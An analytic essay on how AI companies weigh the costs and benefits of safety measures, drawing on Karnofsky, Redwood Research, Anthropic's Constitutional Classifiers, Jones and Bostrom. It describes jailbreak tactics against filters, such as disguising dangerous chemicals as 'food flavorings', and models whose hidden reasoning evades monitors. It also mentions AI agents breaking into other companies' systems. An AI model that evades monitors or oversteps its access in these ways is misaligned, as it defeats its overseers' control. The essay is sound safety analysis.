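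## The case for cheap, imperfect measures at AI companies, and the objections

A company that can rank its possible safeguards still has to decide how much business it will give up for them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, thinks companies and their critics should look for measures that place little burden on the business. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says people should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". This is a version of the budget rule that counts lost sales, delays and annoyed customers as well as engineering time.

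Karnofsky expects burdensome measures with modest benefits to backfire. They take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, since those employees usually do the work. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. If this happens often enough, people turn against safety work in general.

Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic's security work. The old framework led the company to concentrate on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers those limits a pretty good bet, but worries that they drew effort away from many small improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He also asks whether it is better for a model to resist jailbreaks very well on a few topics or fairly well on many, but doesn't claim to know.

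He also wants cheap measures because rivals might copy them. Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the total risk. If one adopts an expensive measure that removes 90% of its risk and nobody follows, the total falls by 18%. If it develops a cheap measure that removes only 50%, and three rivals copy it, the total falls by 40%.

"Cheap" measures here are ones that are cheap to use, though they may be expensive to develop. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky compares them to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. A company might likewise spend heavily to develop a safety technique that everyone can then use at little cost.

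### The cage-free egg analogy

Karnofsky cofounded Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. When it became interested in farm animals, many activists were handing out leaflets about veganism or hoping for a ban on factory farming. The funder backed campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Companies soon agreed because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. Karnofsky puts compliance with the pledges at around 50%, maybe more, and calls this work the funder's most successful programme.

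Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people should consider approaching AI the way cage-free campaigners approached hen welfare. A cage-free hen may still have a bad life, so the campaigners had to be comfortable with making the situation better when they couldn't make it good. He thinks AI companies could do many things that would make the world a lot safer without losing the race, but that getting the risk down to a low level would take government rules that bind everyone.

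The analogy works less well if AI risk is very high. A farm that gets rid of its cages helps its own hens whatever other farms do, but one AI company's failure could harm everybody. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and four of them halve theirs, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 4.9% to 3.0%, a reduction of about 40%. If each company starts with a 50% chance, the same halving lowers the overall chance only from 97% to 84%.

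It is also much easier to see whether a hen is in a cage than whether a monitor catches half of what it should. Animal welfare campaigners had a standard they could ask for by name. Karnofsky says someone still has to find out which cheap measures reduce AI risk and define them clearly enough for outsiders to demand them.

Karnofsky has a large personal interest in the answer. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder. His interviewer put the family's stake in the company at tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called this a legitimate concern and said that people shouldn't trust him, but should consider whether his arguments make sense. The view that AI companies can do a lot of good without falling behind is convenient for someone who part-owns one, but some of his arguments have support from people outside the companies.

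### Better techniques or a larger safety budget

One of them is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even when their motives are uncertain. Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes his model of a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can develop techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or get the developer to sacrifice more.

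Suppose each measure halves the remaining risk and slows the company down by 5%, and the company will accept a slowdown of 10%. It can adopt two measures, which leave 25% of the risk. If researchers find equally effective measures that each slow the company down by only 2.5%, it can adopt four, which leave about 6%. Accepting a 20% slowdown with the original measures would have the same effect. With both changes, the company could adopt eight measures and leave about 0.4%, if researchers can find eight that work independently.

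The company may not use the time it saves for safety, though. If it was satisfied with leaving 25% of the risk, more efficient measures will just cut its slowdown from 10% to 5%.

Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer to which the model applies. A "rushed reasonable developer" has the same beliefs and values as the person who wants safety, but is under pressure. For example, it might have a rival a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that rival caught up. Because it also wants safety, it will put whatever resources it can spare into the measures that reduce risk most.

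Making such a developer more capable can therefore lead it to spend more on safety, because further progress becomes less valuable to it. Shlegeris adds that the effect is weaker in practice, since advances spread to rivals through products, new hires and hacking. Less reasonable developers can also use this argument to justify what they wanted to do anyway.

In the other case, "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risk, but people who care more have some power over the developer. For example, employees might threaten to quit. If management will make concessions up to a certain limit and lets those employees choose them, they will pick the measures that they think reduce risk most within that limit, so the model still applies.

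### When developers don't choose efficiently

The model fails when the people putting pressure on a company have different ideas about what is dangerous. The company then tries to satisfy them as cheaply as possible. Suppose one measure removes 40% of the risk and costs $10 million, but is hard to explain. Another removes 2%, costs $3 million and satisfies a regulator. The first removes six times as much risk per dollar, but the company will choose the second. If the regulator then demands more, the company may buy several more measures of the same kind.

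Shlegeris expects this to happen with staff who haven't thought much about the risks, with outside assessors who have to persuade a particular audience, and with laws that name specific safeguards. A legal limit on total risk would in theory let a company choose the most efficient measures. He doubts that regulators will set one, because he expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover per year, and regulators who believed that would do something much more drastic. If they set a limit anyway, he would expect the companies' risk assessments to be wrong.

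In these cases he recommends asking how hard it would be to get a company to adopt a measure. That depends partly on its cost, but also on whether people can understand it, who happens to like it and whether outsiders can verify it.

Shlegeris still thinks a few employees implementing cheap techniques could be an important source of safety. But he has become less keen on this approach and now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He worries that imagining himself in a company's position has made him think too much about what people with little influence can achieve. Someone who asks a company only for cheap measures won't learn whether it would have agreed to expensive ones.

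Karnofsky would reply that asking for too much causes a backlash. Both could be right about different companies, and neither offers measurements of how companies respond to larger requests. The answer also depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good if safety mainly takes care and competent execution, but that things look grim for everyone if it takes much more than that.

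### Spending heavily on a few tasks

A company could also make a very large sacrifice on a small part of its work. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, points out that the usual argument against expensive safeguards assumes that a company applies them to everything. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by *m*, and the company uses it on a fraction *f* of otherwise similar tasks, then:

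added cost = *f* × (*m* − 1)

| Cost of a protected task | Share of tasks protected | Added cost overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 1% | 9% |
| 100 times normal | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 100 times normal | 1% | 99% |

Spending 100 times as much on one task in 1,000 is affordable because it raises the total bill by only about 10%, but doing so on one task in 100 nearly doubles the bill. The extra money could pay for many more checks while a model works, or for a different model that is easier to understand and more thoroughly tested.

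The company first has to know which tasks are risky. The share of total risk removed is the share that lies in the protected tasks times the fraction of it that the safeguard removes. If the protected tasks contain only half of the risk, even a perfect safeguard leaves the other half. Improving the safeguard from 99.9% to 99.95% effective would then remove another 0.025% of the total. Choosing tasks that contain 51% of the risk instead of 50% would remove another 1%, or 40 times as much.

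Gooen thinks it is obvious that building frontier models is critical and that moving a large company's database matters more than moving a small local one. Companies can arrange their work so that only a few tasks are dangerous. For instance, most employees can't make payments from the company's bank account and have to ask one of the few who can.

This second approach seems more promising against an agent that wants to cause harm, because such an agent would try to make a dangerous task look routine. Without access to the account, it can't make a payment, however innocent the payment looks. But Gooen accepts that risk might be spread too widely for either approach to work. An AI system that gives thousands of managers slightly bad advice may do a lot of damage without any single task standing out.

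### A worked case: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks show how a safeguard can become practical. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and took too much computing power to be practical.

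Anthropic then made the cheaper version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86%, with only the model's own training to stop them, to 4.4%. They therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that the model would have answered, which amounts to halving the risk a little over four times. They added 23.7% to computing costs, or about 5.5% per halving.

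The classifiers did less well in a public challenge in February 2025, which Anthropic describes in its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*. In the challenge, 339 people with some success at jailbreaking spent about 3,700 hours attacking a demonstration system. The system held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Real attackers would have a harder time, because the demonstration told participants whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't fix any weaknesses during the challenge.

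The 2025 filters checked the user's messages and the model's answers separately. Attackers could get a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the question. Anthropic's next design read both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares it with the older design and two later ones:

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
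|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last two designs save money by using more expensive checks on only part of the material, much as Gooen suggests. In the two-stage design, a small filter reads everything and passes about 10% of it to a filter that costs three times as much to run. If the small filter costs one unit, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with three units for using the large filter on everything. Better software and newer models account for the rest of the saving.

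The final version replaces the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to 0.055 × 3, or about 0.17 units, roughly an eighth of the two-stage total. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% of what it takes to run one of the company's large models.

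The final version is clearly cheaper, but the evidence that it is safer is weaker. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the older design, testers would have expected to find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison with the two-stage design provides even weaker evidence. But at under 4% of the cost, the final version would be a big improvement even if it were no safer.

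The fall in false refusals is also smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure is for a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was an increase that wasn't statistically significant. In the table, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

The filters take staff time as well as computing power. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes people across the company fitting the filters into its products, handling complaints about false alarms, deciding which customers should get exemptions, and making sure partners who offer Claude run the same filters. He credits the old safety framework with getting this done, but is "pretty uncertain" that it was worth the effort. The filters cover only a few kinds of dangerous request, and the same staff could have worked on something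 else.

Other companies can use the same idea. OpenAI has a system in which a quick filter checks for dangerous topics and triggers a more expensive one when needed. This fits Karnofsky's hope that cheap safeguards will spread, though it doesn't show that either company copied the other.

Attacks are also becoming easier to automate. Experts outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached its goal of automating its own attacks in October 2026, ahead of schedule. The goal required finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the reward programme's participants combined. This helps Anthropic repair gaps sooner, but an attacker with a similar system would no longer need hundreds of people.

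### Monitors that are not the main defence

The probe is valuable partly because it makes different mistakes from the other filters. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and the larger filter were less correlated than the scores of two ordinary filters. Combining the probe with the larger filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary filters, even though the two ordinary filters use more compute. Anthropic chose the best weighting for each pair using the same exchanges it tested them on, which probably makes the results look a little better than they should. However, giving the probe and the filter equal weight worked nearly as well.

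Anthropic now uses related methods to watch for misbehaviour by the models themselves. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. Lindsey's team, which works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

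Most monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning, and that text may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

If a company's main monitor gets worse, the company could end up depending on its backup. Suppose a monitor that reads text catches 90% of harmful actions and a backup internal monitor catches half of the rest, so 5% get through. If the text monitor's catch rate drops to 50%, 25% get through, even though the internal monitor is no worse. The company would then have good reason to spend heavily on improving the internal monitor, or to give the model less to do.

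### Appearance in place of safety

Cheap measures may attract companies because they look good. A company can announce a new monitor, win praise and avoid the harder question of whether to release the model at all. Lawmakers may also decide that an industry with so many safeguards doesn't need regulation.

Karnofsky thinks cheap measures make regulation easier, because lawmakers are more willing to require what companies already do. That seems plausible, but lawmakers could also end up requiring only cheap measures. He acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

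Redwood Research's post recommends techniques that still work when the company using them isn't very sincere. Shlegeris favours AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to. He favours it partly because outsiders can test this better than they can test a model's motives. A public challenge like Anthropic's is also hard to fake, because the company had to admit that somebody won. But Anthropic chose the questions, and a company that wanted to look safe could choose a hazard it already handled well.

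Testing also has to be ongoing. A commenter on the post worries that models are getting better at hacking, and that many monitors are themselves programs a model could attack. A control technique that passes a fair test this year might fail against next year's model.

### False confidence and risk compensation

People may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who studied American car safety rules in 1975. Engineers had estimated that highway deaths would be 20% higher without the required safety devices. Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour had cancelled almost all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that the devices had reduced deaths among people in cars but increased pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

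Later evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study of US seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. Risk compensation can happen, but it doesn't necessarily cancel a safeguard's benefit.

The amount of extra risk needed to cancel the benefit depends on the catch rate. If a safeguard stops a share *c* of the harm, and the company responds by multiplying its risky activity by *k*, then:

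harm compared with before = (1 − *c*) × *k*

A check that prevents 50% of the harm from a risky activity still helps unless the company at least doubles that activity. A check that prevents only 10% stops helping once the activity grows by about 11%.

Weak checks are therefore most dangerous when people overrate them. Suppose a company believes that a new check halves the risk from its agents, so it increases the amount of dangerous work it gives them by 50%. If the check catches half of what the other safeguards miss, the expected harm falls by 25%. If it catches only 5%, the expected harm rises by about 43%. In that case the company would have been safer without the check, which is a good reason to measure what a check adds before giving the agents more to do.

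An increase in risky activity isn't purely a loss, since the agents' work may be valuable, just as drivers benefit from arriving sooner. But an AI company gets most of the profit from its agents while other people bear much of the risk. It may therefore accept extra risk that leaves everyone else worse off, like a driver who speeds because a seat belt protects him, even though it doesn't protect pedestrians.

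Nobody seems to have measured how much more risk AI companies take because they have safeguards. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which found no large effect from developers' growing trust in its automated code reviewer. Before installing a check, a cautious company could set a limit on how much risky work its agents may do, and raise it only after measuring the results.

### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

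Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, make a more radical argument. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her get higher first, so the kind thing to do is refuse. They argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk, and they present this as a puzzle that anyone who favours such measures should be able to solve. It has four premises:

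1. A serious failure will happen. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is dramatic with suitable numbers. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of failing each year until it first fails, and a safety measure cuts this to 5%. A failure in the first year does one unit of damage, and the damage a failure would do grows by 5% a year. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure, depending on how long AI stays dangerous.

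| How long AI stays dangerous | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 30 years | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| 50 years | 1.71 | 2.35 |
| Forever | 1.82 | 20 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain, and the measure makes the first failure 11 times as bad on average. If it ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers find a reliable way to make AI safe, the measure reduces the expected damage by 37%. With these numbers, the measure does more good than harm if the danger lasts less than about 31 years.

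Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to end the danger, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that precision gets harder as the target shrinks, while causing damage takes no precision, and that even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will ever be perfect, but the first premise holds only if failure is certain, or at least likely enough over a long enough period.

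The second premise is weaker against measures that limit damage. A climber with a net below her can fall from higher up and be hurt less. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind can be valuable, and that handles fixed to the rock might prevent a fall or soften it. But they think damage control has the same limits as prevention, and may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. The premise also stops applying once a fall is high enough to kill, because falling further makes no difference. They reply that AI may have no such limit, since it could do worse things than kill everyone.

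The third premise is plausible, but it concerns only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but reduces the total death toll from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that saving the village is right, but argue that AI is different because nobody can be sure that later disasters will happen regardless.

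But the same point holds without certainty. If companies keep developing AI after each failure, the expected harm in any year is the chance of a failure that year times the damage it would do. A measure that halves each year's chance of failure therefore halves each year's expected harm, however fast the damage grows. The date of the first failure matters only if it changes what happens next. An early disaster might frighten people into stopping, so preventing it could lead to more deaths later.

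Small failures haven't had that effect so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new models since their agents broke into other companies' systems, though Lindsey reports that such incidents led Anthropic to invest more in finding out why its models misbehave. A failure that killed 10,000 people would presumably cause a much stronger reaction, but it might be a bad one. Companies can also learn from attempts they block.

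The fourth premise is hard to reject, but applying it means counting benefits too. As Cappelen and colleagues note, maintenance checklists may have helped make larger aircraft possible, and larger aircraft have deadlier crashes. Few people would give up air travel for that reason. It is far less clear that AI's benefits could outweigh a catastrophe, and Cappelen and colleagues think relying on that would be a dangerous gamble.

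Their argument is strongest against safeguards that make a company or its investors confident enough to build more powerful systems sooner. A cheap monitor with an exaggerated catch rate could well cause this kind of risk compensation across the whole industry. The argument is much weaker against limits on what an agent can access, because these reduce the damage from a failure whenever it happens.

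## How much a small reduction in risk is worth

A company with 30 weeks of engineering time can rank its projects by how much harm each prevents per week of work. But the company can't tell from the ranking whether the projects near the bottom are worth doing, or whether it should find more than 30 weeks. Raising a safeguard's reliability from 99.9% to 99.95% can come last in the ranking and still be worth far more than the engineering time it takes.

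Suppose that, without a safeguard, a hazard has a 10% chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 800 million expected deaths. A safeguard that works 99.9% of the time cuts this to 800,000, and one that works 99.95% of the time cuts it to 400,000, so the upgrade saves 400,000 lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $10 million, the upgrade is worth $4 trillion.

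An independent check that stops half the harm getting past the safeguard would also save 400,000 lives and would probably cost less, so the company should buy the check first. The upgrade would then save 200,000 lives, worth $2 trillion, because the check would already have halved the harm getting through. The company should buy both unless the upgrade costs more than that.

Doubts about the safeguard hardly change the upgrade's value. Even with a 1% chance that the safeguard catches only half of cases, the upgrade saves an expected 396,000 lives, though that is now only 8% of the expected deaths.

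The guess about the hazard matters much more. If the hazard's probability without safeguards is one in a million instead of one in ten, the upgrade saves four lives, worth $40 million. That would still pay for 25 weeks of work by a large team.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate it from choices such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs.

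The upgrade lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 20,000, which is worth $500 per person at $10 million per life. But that is an American figure, and most people in the world have much less to spend on safety. If the worldwide average were $2 million, the upgrade would be worth $800 billion. Using one figure for everybody avoids treating poor people's lives as less valuable, but the total no longer measures what people would pay.

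The figure is also less reliable for large risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death probably can't pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance. A 50% check on the unguarded hazard would lower everyone's risk by five percentage points. At the same rate, that is worth $500,000 per person, which is more than most people have. The dollar value of the small upgrade is therefore easier to defend than that of the check, even though the check is much more useful.

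### How much a country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much the United States should spend on preventing AI from causing human extinction. The detailed results come from a March 2025 draft, and his published chapter has the same headline figures.

Jones starts by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. Americans cut back on economic activity during the pandemic, in effect spending about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones accepts that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

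If a life is valued at $10 million, a rough calculation makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per person. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

Jones's model therefore includes the effect of spending. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years and then faces a single chance of extinction. The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. In the main version:

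- The chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

If *x* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, then:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ

The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Every further year of GDP would halve the removable part again, so returns diminish as they do with radiation shielding. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

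| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
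| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

But the best amount to spend can also be zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main version buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, and people would do better to spend nothing.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks of up to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Allowing initial risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

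The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much spending reduces risk. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk would be removed by spending a year's GDP, and Jones tries values from zero to 99% of the removable risk. The result is good evidence that large spending could be worthwhile if the money buys safeguards that work. But 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, and spending it on reviewers who all miss the same defects would remove very little risk.

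The model also assumes a single decision-maker who bears the whole risk. But an AI company pays the full cost of its upgrade and receives almost none of the $4 trillion benefit, so it may reject an upgrade that is well worth the cost to society as a whole. Jones mentions taxing AI chips to fund safety research but doesn't analyse the idea.

### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

A measure can cost far less than $10 million per life saved and still be a poor use of money. Suppose the upgrade costs $1 billion, and a health programme can save a life for $5,000 (both figures are invented). The programme would save 200,000 lives for the same money. The upgrade would save 400,000 if the hazard's unguarded probability is 10%, but only 40,000 if it is 1%.

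In the second case the upgrade is still worth $400 billion, 400 times its cost, but the health programme saves five times as many lives. The value of a statistical life helps us judge whether money is better spent on safety than on ordinary consumption, but not whether the upgrade is the best way to save lives.

How much this matters depends on who is spending the money. An AI company that cancels its upgrade is unlikely to send $1 billion to clinics, and may well spend it on training another model. A government or charity that could fund either the upgrade or the clinics has a much stronger reason to compare them.

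A rich society could also do both. The cheapest health programmes would run out of people to help long before they had absorbed trillions of dollars. Extinction would also end all present lives and prevent all future ones. In Jones's model, counting even one future generation the size of the present population nearly doubles the best level of spending.

But these replies depend on the risk estimate being roughly right. Researchers can compare death rates in places with and without a health programme, but nobody can observe how often an upgrade prevents extinction. A donor who thinks the 10% is little more than a guess could reasonably prefer the clinics.

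### A stricter test from British safety law

British safety law can require a safety measure even when its costs exceed its benefits, which plain cost–benefit analysis would not. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret this phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. An employer must reduce a risk unless it can prove that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

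If *d* is the point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, the two tests are:

plain cost–benefit analysis: buy if cost < benefit

gross disproportion: buy unless cost > *d* × benefit

The law requires *d* to be greater than one but doesn't set an exact value. Suppose *d* is ten, and an upgrade that addresses a much smaller hazard would prevent 0.4 deaths in expectation. The upgrade has a benefit of $4 million and a cost of $25 million, so it fails the cost–benefit test. The company still has to buy it, because the cost is 6.25 times the benefit, which is less than ten.

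If the company first adds an independent check that catches half of what the existing safeguard misses, the upgrade prevents only 0.2 deaths, worth $2 million. The upgrade then costs 12.5 times its benefit, so the company may refuse it. A cheap check can therefore justify skipping an expensive upgrade, but only if the check really catches that half.

The company can't refuse the upgrade merely because another project removes more risk per dollar, or because its safety budget has run out. This restriction protects people who bear a risk without sharing in the profits, and it leaves a margin in case risk estimates are too low. But spending $25 million on a $4 million benefit may use up money that could save more lives elsewhere. For the upgrade worth $4 trillion, the choice of test matters only if the upgrade costs more than that.

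### When waiting costs lives

Safety work can also delay a system that would save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of failure was below 97%, because even a 3% chance of another 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

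People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Leaving out a small correction for the years people live in the meantime, waiting pays as long as:

current risk × share of it removed per year > share of people who die per year × chance that a launch succeeds

Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so a year of waiting also leads to the deaths of about 2% of people who would have survived. These nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of waiting lowers it by five points and leads to the deaths of about 1.25% of people who would have survived, so the best wait is much longer.

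| Share of risk removed per year | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Other assumptions can make these dates earlier or later. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the 8.1-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best time to launch is immediately.

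Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system is built, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because a badly run pause could do harm, such as by pushing the work into military programmes.

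The model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, which is less than a third of the model's yearly death rate of 2.5%. The model spreads the risk of death evenly over time, but people with an average of 40 years left are less likely to die in the early years. With a death rate of 0.8%, the first year of waiting in the 20% example adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk from ordinary deaths and removes two points of risk from AI. The best wait would then be several years instead of eight months.

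Even at the lower death rate, delay is a much stronger argument against the upgrade than against the check. A 50% reliable check on an otherwise unguarded 10% chance of extinction saves 400 million lives in expectation, as many as are lost worldwide in more than six years. The upgrade from 99.9% to 99.95% saves as many lives as are lost worldwide in just over two days. If a launch would end most deaths, the upgrade would not justify a delay of 25 weeks, during which nearly 30 million people die. Delaying an ordinary chatbot does far less harm, and engineers can often finish an upgrade while other work continues.

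Critics object most to counting only people now alive. If only they count, extinction is no worse than eight billion separate deaths, and protecting future generations adds nothing to the value of a delay. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% example, this lengthened the wait from eight months to 11 years. The risk would by then be about 6%, and people could still expect to live about another 1,000 years.

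Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this restriction all things considered, and that studying one part of ethics at a time is useful. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but the paper also calls risky surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without repeating that the analogy depends on ignoring future people.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly leaves out what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

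Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient can study the risks of surgery before deciding, and that the analysis leaves open who should decide about AI. But a patient can refuse surgery, whereas people who object to an AI launch would have to live with its consequences anyway.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 77%.

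### Do small reductions add up?

Valuing the upgrade at $4 trillion assumes that people will probably survive all the other hazards. If they have only a 1% chance of surviving those, halving a 10% risk raises their overall chance of survival from 0.90% to 0.95%, which saves four million lives in expectation instead of 400 million. Likewise, the upgrade saves 4,000 lives in expectation instead of 400,000. Each safeguard becomes more valuable as people reduce the other hazards.

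Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a related argument about projects that are likely to fail. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a dialogue about a company that wants to build trading drones and whose leader isn't worried about security. A security expert explains that more effort often multiplies the odds of success and doesn't add a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds are successes divided by failures, then:

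chance of success = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Plotting this chance against the logarithm of the odds gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. The table shows the effect of multiplying the odds by five.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

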